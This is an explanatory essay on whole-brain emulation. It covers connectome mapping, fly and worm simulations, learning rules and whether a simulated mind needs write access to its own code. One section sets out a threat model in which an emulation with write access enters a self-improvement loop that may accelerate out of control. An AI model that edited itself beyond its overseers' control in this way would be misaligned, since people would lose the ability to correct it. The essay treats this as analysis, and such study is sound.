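# Brain simulation as a route to human-level AI, and whether a simulated brain must be able to change its own code

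## What a brain simulation is, and the argument about its code

A brain simulation is a computer model that reproduces the activity of all or part of a brain. Neuroscientists build such models to study how brains work. A more ambitious proposal is to copy one person's brain in enough detail that the copy thinks and acts as that person would. If this worked, it would produce a machine with human-level intelligence without anyone designing that intelligence. One argument is that such a copy would be safe but of little use if it could not change its own code, and useful but dangerous if it could. This argument is hard to state precisely, mostly because "its own code" can mean three different things.

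Brains work largely through neurons, cells that send each other brief electrical pulses, or spikes. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. Signals pass between neurons at junctions called synapses. A synapse's strength is how much a spike in the sending neuron raises or lowers the chance that the receiving neuron will fire. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found complete connectomes only for small animals, with about ten for the roundworm *C. elegans* and a few for the fruit fly. In the mouse, the largest densely mapped piece was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. A working model needs more than a connectome, which is a static wiring diagram. Maps made with electron microscopes also leave out most of the chemistry that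 sets how strong a synapse is.

### Simulation, emulation and brain-inspired AI

The term "brain simulation" covers both crude and detailed models of the brain. A whole-brain emulation, or emulation for short, is a simulation faithful enough to behave as the copied brain would. The usual reference for the idea is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They took the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator is a program that imitates another machine's inner workings as well as its results.

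Their strict definition treats a brain as a system with a state $x(t)$, which changes from moment to moment under a rule $f$ and produces outputs through a second rule $g$:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

Here $I$ is the input from the senses and $O$ is the output, such as commands to muscles. A computer model *simulates* the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It *emulates* the brain if its update rule also matches $f$ when the brain's states are translated into the model's. Probably no model of a brain could stay within that tolerance for long, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences at the start grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore use a weaker standard, which requires the model to stay within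 the range of behaviour expected from the original brain under the same noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a language model trained on someone's diary to show why the inner workings matter. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions quite well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer would contain whatever trace the event left in the brain, so it would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

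Sandberg and Bostrom rank brain simulations by how faithful they are. A model at a low level shows only the general kinds of activity typical of a brain, such as sleep and waking. A higher-level model has the full range of human behaviour and learning, but not those of any particular person. A model above that keeps most of one person's memories and skills, and a copy at a still higher level can hold a job that normally takes a human. Discussions of emulation as a route to human-level AI concern these higher levels. They all include learning, so a copy that retained nothing from the previous day would not qualify.

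Brain-inspired AI, unlike emulation, borrows principles or circuits from brains without copying any one brain. The critic Tyler, in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, rejects emulation as a likely route to intelligent machines but does not object to searching the brain for clues, and points out that engineers learned to fly without scanning birds. The border between the two approaches is blurry. Someone could start with a faithful copy and replace one part after another until it was no longer an emulation. The forum thread *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* calls such a system "neuromorphic", meaning roughly that it is built from brain-like parts but is no longer a copy of any particular person.

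### Where the idea of emulation as a route to AI comes from

The economist Robin Hanson gave an early version of the case in the magazine Extropy (1994). Hanson reasoned that writing human-level software from scratch might be among the hardest design tasks there are, while computers kept getting faster and models of single brain cells kept improving. If so, people might be able to copy a brain well before they could explain one. Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it is written in.

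Sandberg and Bostrom turned the idea into an engineering plan, which grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford. Their central hypothesis, which is close to Hanson's, is that emulating a brain requires a database of the relevant low-level facts about it and the local rules by which its parts change from moment to moment, but not knowledge of why a given piece of cortex is organised as it is. They add that some understanding is unavoidable in practice, since somebody has to decide which facts are relevant. The workshop deliberately left aside the social and economic consequences of brain emulation.

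Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists brain emulation as one of several paths to a mind far beyond the human level, along with AI designed by hand, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. According to Katja Grace's summary of the relevant chapter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), emulation would take three technologies (scanning, translating scans into a model, and hardware to run it), which looked attainable by very roughly the middle of the century. AI researchers were sharply split on emulation. In a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller that Grace cites, respondents could pick several research approaches that might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Among participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46% picked emulation, compared with 0% among the hundred most cited authors in AI.

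The field is still small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that fewer than 500 people worldwide worked directly on its goals.

### Three things that "its own code" can mean

A laptop set up to play games written for an old console has three separate things on it. The emulator imitates the console's chips and is the same for every game. The game file holds everything particular to one game. The saved game records where the player was when they saved.

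A brain simulation has a counterpart for each:

- **Simulator code** corresponds to the emulator. It is the general program that steps neurons and synapses forward in time, and it is the same for every brain.
- **Brain data** correspond to the game file. They are the wiring, connection strengths and cell properties of one brain, and they are what makes the simulation a copy of Alice and not of Bob.
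- **The momentary state of activity** corresponds to the saved game. It records which neurons are firing right now and how close the others are to firing, and it changes many times a second.

The simulator code is the rule $f$ in the formula above. The state $x$ contains both the brain data and the momentary activity, which differ mainly in how fast they change.

The comparison fails in one important way, because playing a game does not alter the game file, but a brain changes its own connections all the time. These changes, which neuroscientists call plasticity, are how a brain learns. In a simulation with plasticity, the simulator code contains rules for strengthening and weakening synapses, and each time it applies them it overwrites some of the brain data. The data therefore changes without anyone editing it. A simulation can also be frozen, meaning that its connection strengths never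 change in the long term. It can then think and react but cannot form lasting memories.

Tyler's more general objection to the comparison is that a real brain has no natural split between a program and the machine that runs it, because "brain hardware and software are muddled together." That seems right about brains, but the distinction can still be useful for simulations, since programmers have to draw the line somewhere to write the program at all. Because brains have no natural split, programmers have some choice about where to draw it. One team might store each synapse's learning speed as brain data, while another might use a single learning speed for all synapses and write it into the simulator code. The same operation could therefore count as editing the data in one system and editing the code in the other.

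### Write access and the self-improvement loop

Write access is the power to change simulator code or brain data directly rather than through learning. Humans have almost no write access to their own brains. A person who practises the piano for a year will strengthen some connections, but cannot pick out a synapse and set its strength to a chosen value. In a simulated brain, setting that value is an ordinary edit to a file. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* gives examples of how engineers could influence what the simulated mind finds pleasant: they could make any neuron fire at any time, set how much of a signalling chemical it releases, or change the number of receptors on a cell's surface.

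Hanson imagined hardware that could cheaply "read out" a brain's state and "write in" that state elsewhere, which would allow backups and duplicates. Copying the state leaves its content unchanged, so someone could make a thousand copies of a simulated person without changing anything about that person.

Who would hold write access is a separate question from whether it exists, and there are at least three possible answers.

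An operator might have the ability to change the code. The operator could be a company that wants work done, which the forum thread calls "The Boss", or a laboratory that runs the emulation as an experiment. The operator could then alter any part of the simulated person's brain.

The simulated person might have full or partial control. The thread distinguishes lesser control, such as choosing what to see and hear, from greater control, such as turning an emotion up or down with a knob. Some writers assume the greater kind. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes emulations that raise their intelligence by modifying themselves. LessWrong's *Whole Brain Emulation* lists the ability to keep backups while experimenting on itself as an advantage of an emulated brain.

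Someone could instead start the copy as scanned and lock both the simulator code and the brain data so that nobody could edit either directly. The copy would still learn, unless it was also frozen.

People worry about write access because it could allow a self-improvement loop, in which a system's gains in ability speed up its next gains. For example, a system that is good at designing AI systems could make itself better at designing them, and the improved version would then find further improvements faster. The gains can keep accelerating, or they can die out if each round is harder than the last by more than the system has improved. The idea is about as old as AI research. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) traces it to the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which proposed self-improvement as a topic of study, and to Alan Turing's "child machine", which people would teach as they teach a child. By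 2007, sceptics called the hope of indefinite self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy" and could point to half a century of failed attempts. Bostrom's book adopted two older terms from this debate. A "seed AI" is a modest system that improves its own architecture, and an "intelligence explosion" is the rapid rise to superhuman ability that might follow.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the argument about emulation comes to four claims.

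1. **A faithful copy has human abilities and no more.** By definition, an emulation behaves as the copied brain would. A copy of a competent accountant is a competent accountant.
2. **A whole brain carries much that a task does not need, so practical use requires pruning.** Pruning means removing neurons, synapses or whole regions from a simulation to make it cheaper. In the discussion under Grace's post, one participant asked why an employer would keep the vagus nerve and much of the brain stem in a worker that has no body.
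3. **Pruning and improvement require changing the code.** To remove a region, someone has to delete brain data. To give the copy a better memory than the original had, someone has to alter the brain data, the simulator code or both.
4. **A copy that cannot change its code cannot enter a self-improvement loop.** If every gain takes an edit, and the copy can make no edits, then no gain of its own can feed into the next one.

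This is supposed to create a dilemma. If the code stays as it is, the copy is safe but of little use, because it needs enough computing power to simulate a whole brain and can do no more than the person it was copied from. If the code can be changed, the copy can become more capable and need less computing power, but it can also improve itself, and that improvement may accelerate out of control.

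The phrase "cannot change its code" must mean the same thing throughout the argument. If learning counts as changing the code, only a frozen simulation meets the condition in claim 4. But a frozen simulation is not the faithful copy of claim 1, because a faithful copy learns as a human does. So the argument presumably concerns write access, and the safe copy learns normally but cannot edit the code that runs it.

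The argument also needs a premise to get from claim 3 to the dilemma. Under claim 3, someone must change the code to prune or improve a copy, but the dangerous half of the dilemma is about what the simulated mind itself can do. An operator could have write access when the simulated person does not, and might, for example, prune a copy before its first run, test it, and then lock its code. The argument therefore needs a premise such as that only the mind itself could find the right changes, or that a mind useful enough to be worth running would sooner or later get write access whether or not anyone meant to grant it. Even with that premise, claim 4 makes self-editing only a necessary condition for a loop, and it may not be enough to start one.

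## How a scanned brain becomes a running program

Nobody has yet emulated any animal's brain, but researchers have simulated a worm's nervous system and a fruit fly's brain neuron by neuron. These models give a concrete idea of what simulator code and brain data look like. They also bear on the argument's first claim, which assumes that someone can make a faithful copy of a brain.

### From tissue to a wiring map

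Mapping a brain synapse by synapse destroys it, so the work starts while the animal is alive. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers first record when neurons fire, using electrodes or proteins that glow in active cells. They need these recordings later to set values that a wiring map does not contain and to check whether the finished model behaves like the original brain.

After an animal dies, researchers preserve its brain with chemicals, cut it into slices that are often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then aligns the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes one such method, which starts from a single pixel and finds the other pixels that belong to the same object. The software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two into one,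 and people have to correct these errors by hand. Correcting a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, and a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, according to *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, the project lead of the *State of Brain Emulation Report*.

Two newer techniques could remove most of this labour. PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google, reduces human correction about 80-fold. In expansion microscopy, a swelling polymer enlarges the tissue up to twenty times, so an ordinary light microscope can show synapses. Researchers can also stain expanded tissue for particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly miss. The non-profit E11 Bio uses this staining to give each neuron its own combination of proteins, a kind of barcode, so software can match up pieces of the same neuron.

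For each connection on the map, a simulation also needs at least a sign (whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron) and a strength. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, derived both from images of a fruit fly brain. Software had already predicted, from each synapse's appearance, which neurotransmitter, or signalling chemical, it releases. If more than half of a neuron's outgoing synapses seemed to release GABA or glutamate, they treated the whole neuron as inhibitory, and otherwise as excitatory. They estimated each connection's strength by counting its synapses, with no direct measurement of how strongly it acts.

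The remaining steps are to choose equations for the neurons and synapses, run them, and ideally attach a body. With a body, the simulation forms a closed loop in which motor neurons move simulated limbs, and the movement changes what the sensory neurons receive.

### One neuron, step by step

The fly model uses one of the simplest equations for a spiking neuron, known as "leaky integrate-and-fire". The neuron adds up its inputs, loses some of the total all the time, and fires when the total is high enough. For neuron $i$:

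$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

- $v_i$ is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is its value when nothing is happening, −52 millivolts (mV).
- $g_i$ is the input from synapses, also in mV. It fades with a time constant $\tau$ of 5 milliseconds (ms).
- $T$, which is 20 ms, sets how sluggishly the voltage follows the input.

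When another neuron $j$ fires, the program waits 1.8 ms and then adds a weight $w_{j,i}$ to $g_i$. The weight is 0.275 mV times the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$, with a minus sign if $j$ is inhibitory. If $v_i$ reaches −45 mV, neuron $i$ fires. The program then resets $v_i$ to −52 mV and holds it there for 2.2 ms.

Suppose an excitatory neuron fires once and has 200 synapses onto a resting neuron. The connection's weight is 200 × 0.275 = 55 mV. In each 1 ms step, the program raises $v$ by a twentieth of $g - (v - v_{\text{rest}})$, where $v_{\text{rest}}$ is the resting voltage, and cuts $g$ by a fifth.

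| Time after the input arrives (ms) | Input $g$ (mV) | Voltage $v$ (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0 | −52.0 |
| 1 | 44.0 | −49.3 |
| 2 | 35.2 | −47.2 |
| 3 | 28.2 | −45.7 |
| 4 | 22.5 | −44.6 (fires) |

Finer steps give a slightly later spike, at about 4.3 ms. With 100 synapses instead of 200, the voltage would peak near −47.7 mV and fall back without a spike. Two such inputs 5 ms apart would make the neuron fire, but two inputs 20 ms apart would not, because too much of the first would have leaked away before the second took effect.

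The simulator code consists of these equations, their constants, and a loop that applies the equations to every neuron. The constants are the same for all neurons, so in this model only the brain data distinguishes one neuron from another. It records which neurons each one connects to, through how many synapses, and whether those connections excite or inhibit. The connection weights stay fixed throughout the simulation.

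A neuron in this model is also a single point with no shape. In a real neuron, a signal that arrives on a distant branch reaches the cell body later and weaker than one that arrives close by. More detailed models therefore divide each neuron into many short compartments and calculate the currents in each one. They use a method that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley developed from experiments on squid nerve in the early 1950s. For compartment $a$:

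$$C_a\frac{dV_a}{dt} = -\sum_k G_k\,(V_a - E_k) + \sum_b \frac{V_b - V_a}{R_{ab}} + I_a$$

Here $V_a$ is the compartment's voltage and $C_a$ its capacity to store charge. $G_k$ is how easily current flows through ion channels of type $k$, and $E_k$ is the voltage at which that current changes direction. $R_{ab}$ is the electrical resistance between the compartment and its neighbour $b$, and $I_a$ is the current from synapses. The channels open and close as the voltage changes, so each $G_k$ needs equations of its own. The channels produce the spikes in such a model, so no programmer sets a threshold. But the model has many unknown values. Schons estimates that even a simple model of one neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of parameters or more, and that detailed models often have millions.

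### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring in 1986 after 15 years of work. Zanichelli and colleagues note that this first map was a composite of several worms. Most of the worm's neurons are thought to pass on smoothly varying signals rather than fire spikes, so the fly's equation would not suit them. Simulator code therefore varies across species, though it may be the same for every brain within one species.

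OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began around 2011, combines the worm's wiring with a simulated body. Its builders had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels and inferred the rest from related channels in other animals. The model can crawl in a basic way, and they compared its crawling with videos of real worms. Unlike real worms, it does not yet learn or find food by smell. Signals currently pass from its nervous system to its body but not back. BAAIWorm, a model that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, passes signals in both directions and reproduces the zigzag path of a real worm.

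A complete wiring map of a worm's nervous system has existed for forty years, but no one has used it to build a working simulation of the worm. Critics of brain emulation usually conclude that emulating larger brains is hopeless. Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record. Its head swings by nearly twice its own width each second as it crawls, and the best recordings cover about half of the neurons in a worm held still and less than a third in one that moves freely. Schons fairly answers the claim that emulation is impossible, but concedes that a wiring map is not enough.

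The 2025 report describes an experiment in which Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not go where the wiring map predicted, because neurons also affect each other through chemicals that spread outside synapses.

### The fruit fly's brain without a body

Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, published FlyWire, a connectome of one adult female fly's brain. It has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. Where it overlaps with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain, the strong connections mostly agree, so one fly's map is a reasonable guide to another's. But the main neurons of the mushroom body, which flies need to learn and remember smells, vary a lot between individuals.

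Shiu and colleagues modeled 127,400 of these neurons with the equation above. They took the constants from earlier fly research, except for the 0.275 mV per synapse. They chose that value so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the fly's feeding tube, to about 80% of its maximum firing rate. They then activated chosen neurons in the model and checked which others fired.

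To test the model, researchers identified 106 types of neuron in the feeding area of the brain. They bred flies in which light switched on one type at a time, and watched whether the feeding tube extended. The model predicted that 11 types would trigger the movement, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but always predicting "no" would have been right about 92. Across all 164 predictions the researchers could check, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% without this set of mostly negative cases.

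Two other results are better evidence that the wiring matters. Sugar input activated MN9 in every simulation with the correct wiring, but in only 1 of 100 after the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random. The simulator code was identical in both cases, so the response depended on the brain data. The model also made a new prediction, that certain taste neurons previously linked to salt attraction would suppress feeding, and experiments on living flies confirmed it.

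The model wrongly predicted that a cell type called Usnea would have no effect on feeding. Further experiments suggested that Usnea works through neuropeptides, slow chemical signals that the model omits. The model also has trouble with neurons that inhibit others, because all its neurons are silent until something activates them, and inhibition cannot reduce the activity of a silent neuron. Glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons in flies. When the team assumed that it excites them, the model no longer predicted that bitter tastes suppress feeding.

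Each run lasted one simulated second, and even the strongest sugar input activated only 455 neurons. The model therefore accounts well for a few reflexes but for little else that a fly does.

These experiments are also a small example of write access. The team silenced 200 neurons one at a time, by removing each one's output, to find out which ones feeding depends on. The researchers, not the simulated brain, chose and made every edit.

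### Eon Systems' virtual fly

On 8 March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself and eats. Andregg (2026) announced the fly for the company in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* and credited it with "91% behavior accuracy". Shiu and colleagues had reported the same figure two years earlier for predictions from a model with no body, so it presumably does not measure how well the virtual fly behaves.

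Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, is much more modest. The team joined the 2024 brain model to a published model of the fly's visual system and to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body with 87 joints. Every 15 ms, the program sends the body's sensory signals to the brain model and the brain model's output back to the body. To control the body, it reads only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that descend from a fly's brain to its body. Two of these steer, one sets walking speed, and others start grooming or feeding.

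These neurons move the legs only indirectly, through separate controllers. Earlier researchers had trained the controllers to imitate the movements of real flies, and Eon modified them slightly. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the body. Visual input had so little influence on behaviour that the company called it "decorative". Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing. The statement compares the arrangement to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

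Neuroscientists objected that realistic movement is weak evidence for a realistic brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed this by connecting the 302-neuron connectome of a worm to a fly body. They fed signals from the body into the worm's sensory neurons at random and trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The body walked like a real fly. They argue that a randomly wired network would have done just as well as the worm connectome, because the worm's wiring stayed fixed during training and all the learning took place in the added network.

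It is not entirely clear how far this criticism applies to Eon. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that Eon had used the same training method, deep reinforcement learning, to join the parts, but Eon's own account describes controllers trained by imitation and connections set by hand. Either way, the walking comes from the controllers and could look just as good with a different brain. The choice of when to feed probably does depend on the fly's wiring, given what happened when the earlier model's builders shuffled its weights. Eon has not published the obvious test, running the same virtual fly with random wiring. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that without more detail nobody could tell whether the model was better than a random network. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and is now Eon's head of engineering,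 agreed that the result was not a full copy of a fly and suggested calling it an "embodied model".

Carboncopies, a foundation devoted to brain emulation, argued that a proper test must compare the activity of the model's neurons with known patterns in real flies. This requirement follows from the definition of an emulation.

Maps published later in 2026 fill one gap in Eon's fly. The FlyWire map stops at the neck, but most of the circuits that control a fly's legs are in its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. In June, AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026) reported a map of the brain and nerve cord together, with around 160,000 neurons. In September, a consortium published one for a male fly. According to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from MRC LMB, a Cambridge laboratory that co-led the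 work, this map has 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. Someone building a simulated fly could now follow the wiring from the eyes to the motor neurons of the legs.

Within days, people posted videos of the male fly's brain playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the projects with available source code and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber player, for example, had been trained on one song, made little use of visual input, and could not play other songs.

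### Mouse cortex and human-scale runs

The mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. Researchers have mapped the wiring of one cubic millimetre of its visual cortex and recorded activity from the same animal, although they are still correcting the wiring map. Existing simulations cover single regions. Schons mentions a 50,000-neuron model of a column of visual cortex, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe detailed models of mouse cortex in which algorithms fill in the connections from partial data. A piece of cortex has no behaviour of its own, so researchers can compare such a model only with recorded activity.

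The largest human-scale simulation was run by Fudan University in China in 2024. It had as many neurons as a human brain and ran on about 14,000 graphics processors for around five minutes of simulated time, much more slowly than a real brain. Schons explains that little of the model came from measurement. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which is far too coarse to show single cells or synapses. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain. Zanichelli and colleagues class such human-scale runs as feasibility tests. The runs show that computers can simulate this many simplified neurons, but not that the result would think, because nearly all of the brain data is guesswork.

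### How much detail is enough

The original case for emulation was that engineers could copy a brain's parts without understanding what the parts are for. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that this will probably fail. Cells contain a lot of odd machinery. Engineers who understand what a circuit does can replace it with simple code that does the same job, but without that understanding they have to reproduce every detail that might matter, and they have little idea where to look when the copy malfunctions.

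In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum is doubtful about the prospects of emulation even if thinking is a kind of computation. Some program could then in principle do what a brain does, but it would still be unclear which features of the brain carry out the computation. They might be the pattern of spikes, or might include molecules inside each cell that no connectome records.

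A crude model of the fly brain with one adjustable number got most of the tested reflexes right, which is more than many sceptics would have predicted. Its builders could explain some of its errors, but only because decades of experiments had already established the right answers. A human brain has vastly more circuits whose function nobody knows, and researchers can do far fewer experiments on it.

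Zanichelli and colleagues treat how much detail a model needs as a purely empirical question. They propose to collect everything that might matter (wiring, activity and molecules) from the same individual worms, young zebrafish and flies, and then find out which details a model can do without. This seems the most sensible approach, though an answer from flies may not carry over to humans.

### Bottlenecks and timelines

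The 2025 report's main conclusion is that the field lacks data more than computing power. No one has recorded over 90% of an animal's neurons at once with enough precision to separate individual cells and spikes. Recording a whole mammal brain this way may not be possible for the foreseeable future, because the equipment has to reach deep into living tissue without damaging it. Mapping dead tissue doesn't have this limit, so maps will keep getting larger while recordings fall behind. Researchers would then have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules, which no one can yet do reliably. According to the report, the field also has no agreed standard for judging whether an emulation is faithful, and the dispute over Eon's fly suggests why it needs one.

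Schons estimates that an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons might take three to eight years and about $100 million. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, possibly as late as the 2090s. AI already does much of the tracing, but Schons doubts that it will speed up the other steps as much, because many of them involve handling tissue and can't go faster than the chemistry allows.

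Google's team has since released a preliminary dataset with both activity and wiring from the same young zebrafish, the kind of data that the 2025 report found exceptionally rare. However, the largest complete maps are still of flies. The US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and Januszewski and Jain still describe modelling a human brain as out of reach. The late 2040s therefore seem optimistic for a human emulation.

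That date is for the first human emulation, which would probably be a generic human with nobody's memories. Schons expects builders to combine data from many individuals because no single brain will supply enough. Copying a particular person, such as the accountant in the argument, requires a further advance, for which Schons gives no date.

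## Learning: how a simulated brain changes without new code

To be useful in most jobs, a simulated brain must be able to learn. A simulated accountant that could not learn would forget by the afternoon what it had agreed with a client that morning. The simulated brain therefore has to change itself in one sense, but its program can stay the same because learning changes the brain data.

### Plasticity from milliseconds to weeks

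Brains change on several timescales at once, and a simulation has to store each kind of change somewhere.

| Timescale | What changes in the brain | What changes in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages rise and fall, and neurons fire | The momentary activity |
| Under a second to about a minute | A synapse that has just been busy sends stronger or weaker signals for a while | A temporary adjustment to that synapse |
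| Minutes to hours | Synapses become stronger or weaker in a lasting way | The stored connection strengths |
| Days to weeks | New synapses grow and old ones disappear | The list of connections |

Lasting memories depend on the changes that take minutes or longer. A frozen simulation lacks those, but it can still have the faster ones.

Even growing a synapse does not require new code. The simulator needs a rule for when synapses appear and disappear, and it applies that rule by adding entries to its list of connections or deleting them. Zanichelli and colleagues include synapse growth and loss in their minimum standard for an emulation.

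### One learning rule, worked through

The best-known learning rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP. A synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. The rule therefore strengthens inputs that may have helped cause a spike and weakens those that came too late.

Gerstner (2011) describes a typical experiment, in which researchers make two connected neurons each fire 20 times a second for three seconds, with the receiver always firing 10 ms after the sender. The synapse between them then stays stronger for minutes or hours. If the receiver fires first each time, the synapse becomes weaker instead.

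Let $\Delta t$ be the time of the receiver's spike minus the time of the sender's. Each pair of spikes then changes the synapse's strength $w$ by

$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A_+\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau} & \text{if } \Delta t > 0 \\ -A_-\,e^{\Delta t/\tau} & \text{if } \Delta t < 0 \end{cases}$$

$A_+$ and $A_-$ set the largest change in each direction, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the effect shrinks as the time between the spikes grows. The tutorial for Brian, an open-source program for simulating spiking neurons, uses $A_+ = 0.01$, $A_- = 0.0105$ and $\tau = 20$ ms.

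Suppose a synapse starts at a strength of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and four pairs of spikes arrive a second apart. The first pair changes the strength by $0.01 \times e^{-10/20} \approx 0.0061$.

| Receiver fires | Change in strength | New strength |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms after the sender | +0.0061 | 0.5061 |
| 2 ms after the sender | +0.0090 | 0.5151 |
| 5 ms before the sender | −0.0082 | 0.5069 |
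| 40 ms after the sender | +0.0014 | 0.5083 |

Single pairs make little difference, but 60 pairs like the first would raise the strength from 0.5 to about 0.86.

Brian's tutorial gives each synapse two extra numbers, called traces, because comparing every spike with all earlier ones would be slow. The traces fade with a time constant of 20 ms. When the sender fires, the program raises the sender's trace by 0.01. If the receiver fires 10 ms later, that trace has faded to 0.0061, and the program adds this amount to $w$. The receiver's trace works the same way but is negative, so $w$ falls when the sender fires shortly after the receiver.

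In the Brian simulator, five short lines specify what happens at each spike, and they stay the same however many spikes occur. Those lines are simulator code, the synaptic strength $w$ is brain data, and the traces are part of the momentary activity.

The code also stays the same when experience changes how the simulated brain learns. *Spike-timing dependent plasticity* (Sjöström and Gerstner, 2010) describes models in which $A_-$, which sets how much a connection weakens, depends on how active the receiving neuron has recently been. The neuron then learns differently after a busy period than after a quiet one, but the formula that adjusts $A_-$ is also fixed.

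They also give an example of what one neuron can learn this way. Suppose several neurons always fire in the same order, and together they make a receiving neuron fire near the end of the sequence. STDP strengthens the inputs that arrived before the receiving neuron fired, so it fires earlier when the sequence repeats. Eventually it responds to the start of the pattern, even though no one programmed the pattern in.

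Learning also differs from write access in what determines each change. When a synapse changes through learning, the change depends only on local information, such as when its two neurons fired. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* compares synapses to ants that each do a particular job without knowing the colony's goals. Someone with write access could choose a synapse's strength based on its effect on the whole brain.

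### What a frozen simulation could do

A frozen simulation of a person would start with everything the person knew when scanned. It could presumably recognise faces, follow a sentence, do sums in its head and explain an accounting rule. It would probably keep working memory, which holds something like a phone number in mind for a few seconds, because this seems to depend mainly on ongoing activity and short-lived changes in synapses. Nobody knows how long it would stay coherent. Real brains never stop adjusting their connections, so a frozen one might behave normally for only a few minutes.

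The closest human comparison is Henry Molaison, known to researchers as H.M. In 1953 a surgeon treated his epilepsy by removing parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Afterwards, according to *Memory, modelling and Marr*, he could hold information for a few minutes but could not form long-term memories. He could not recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom. But his intelligence survived, and *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at age 44 and 112 in his early seventies.

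Molaison's case is good evidence that a person can reason well without forming new memories of events. But freezing a simulation would remove more than his surgery did. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, though each day he had no memory of having done it before. He also learned the layout of his house by walking around it daily, according to *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory*. His outer cortex was almost entirely intact, and its synapses presumably kept changing. A frozen copy of his brain would not improve at mirror drawing with practice.

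If the copy were good, a frozen simulation would also keep all its memories from before the scan, whereas Molaison lost some from before his operation, including the death of a favourite uncle three years earlier.

### Short tasks from a saved state

A simulated person who keeps nothing from one task to the next could still be of some use. Suppose an operator spends a morning briefing a copy of Alice on a client's accounts, then saves the copy's state. The operator could load that state, ask one question, and load the same state again for the next question. Each question would go to an Alice who is well briefed and no more tired than she was at the end of that morning.

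The copy can learn normally during each run and lose what it learned at the reset. The briefing works only if the copy can learn, since a frozen Alice would forget most of it within hours. The reset overwrites brain data, but only with an earlier version of the same data, so the operator doesn't need to know what any particular synapse does.

This would suit work that fits into one run, such as checking a contract or translating a letter, but would be much worse for a year-long project. Written notes could carry facts from one run to the next, but the copy would have to read them every time, and notes are a poor substitute for practice. Molaison needed something similar even for the mirror task, a skill he was improving at. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that he received spoken instructions each time he did the task, and that he used them.

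Most language models work roughly this way, since their connection strengths stay fixed while people use them. But a language model can draw directly on all the text in its current input, which may be as long as a book. A frozen human copy would have only the few items in its working memory and whatever it could reread. So the usefulness of language models is weak evidence that frozen copies would be useful. A copy that learns during each run and is then reset seems much more promising.

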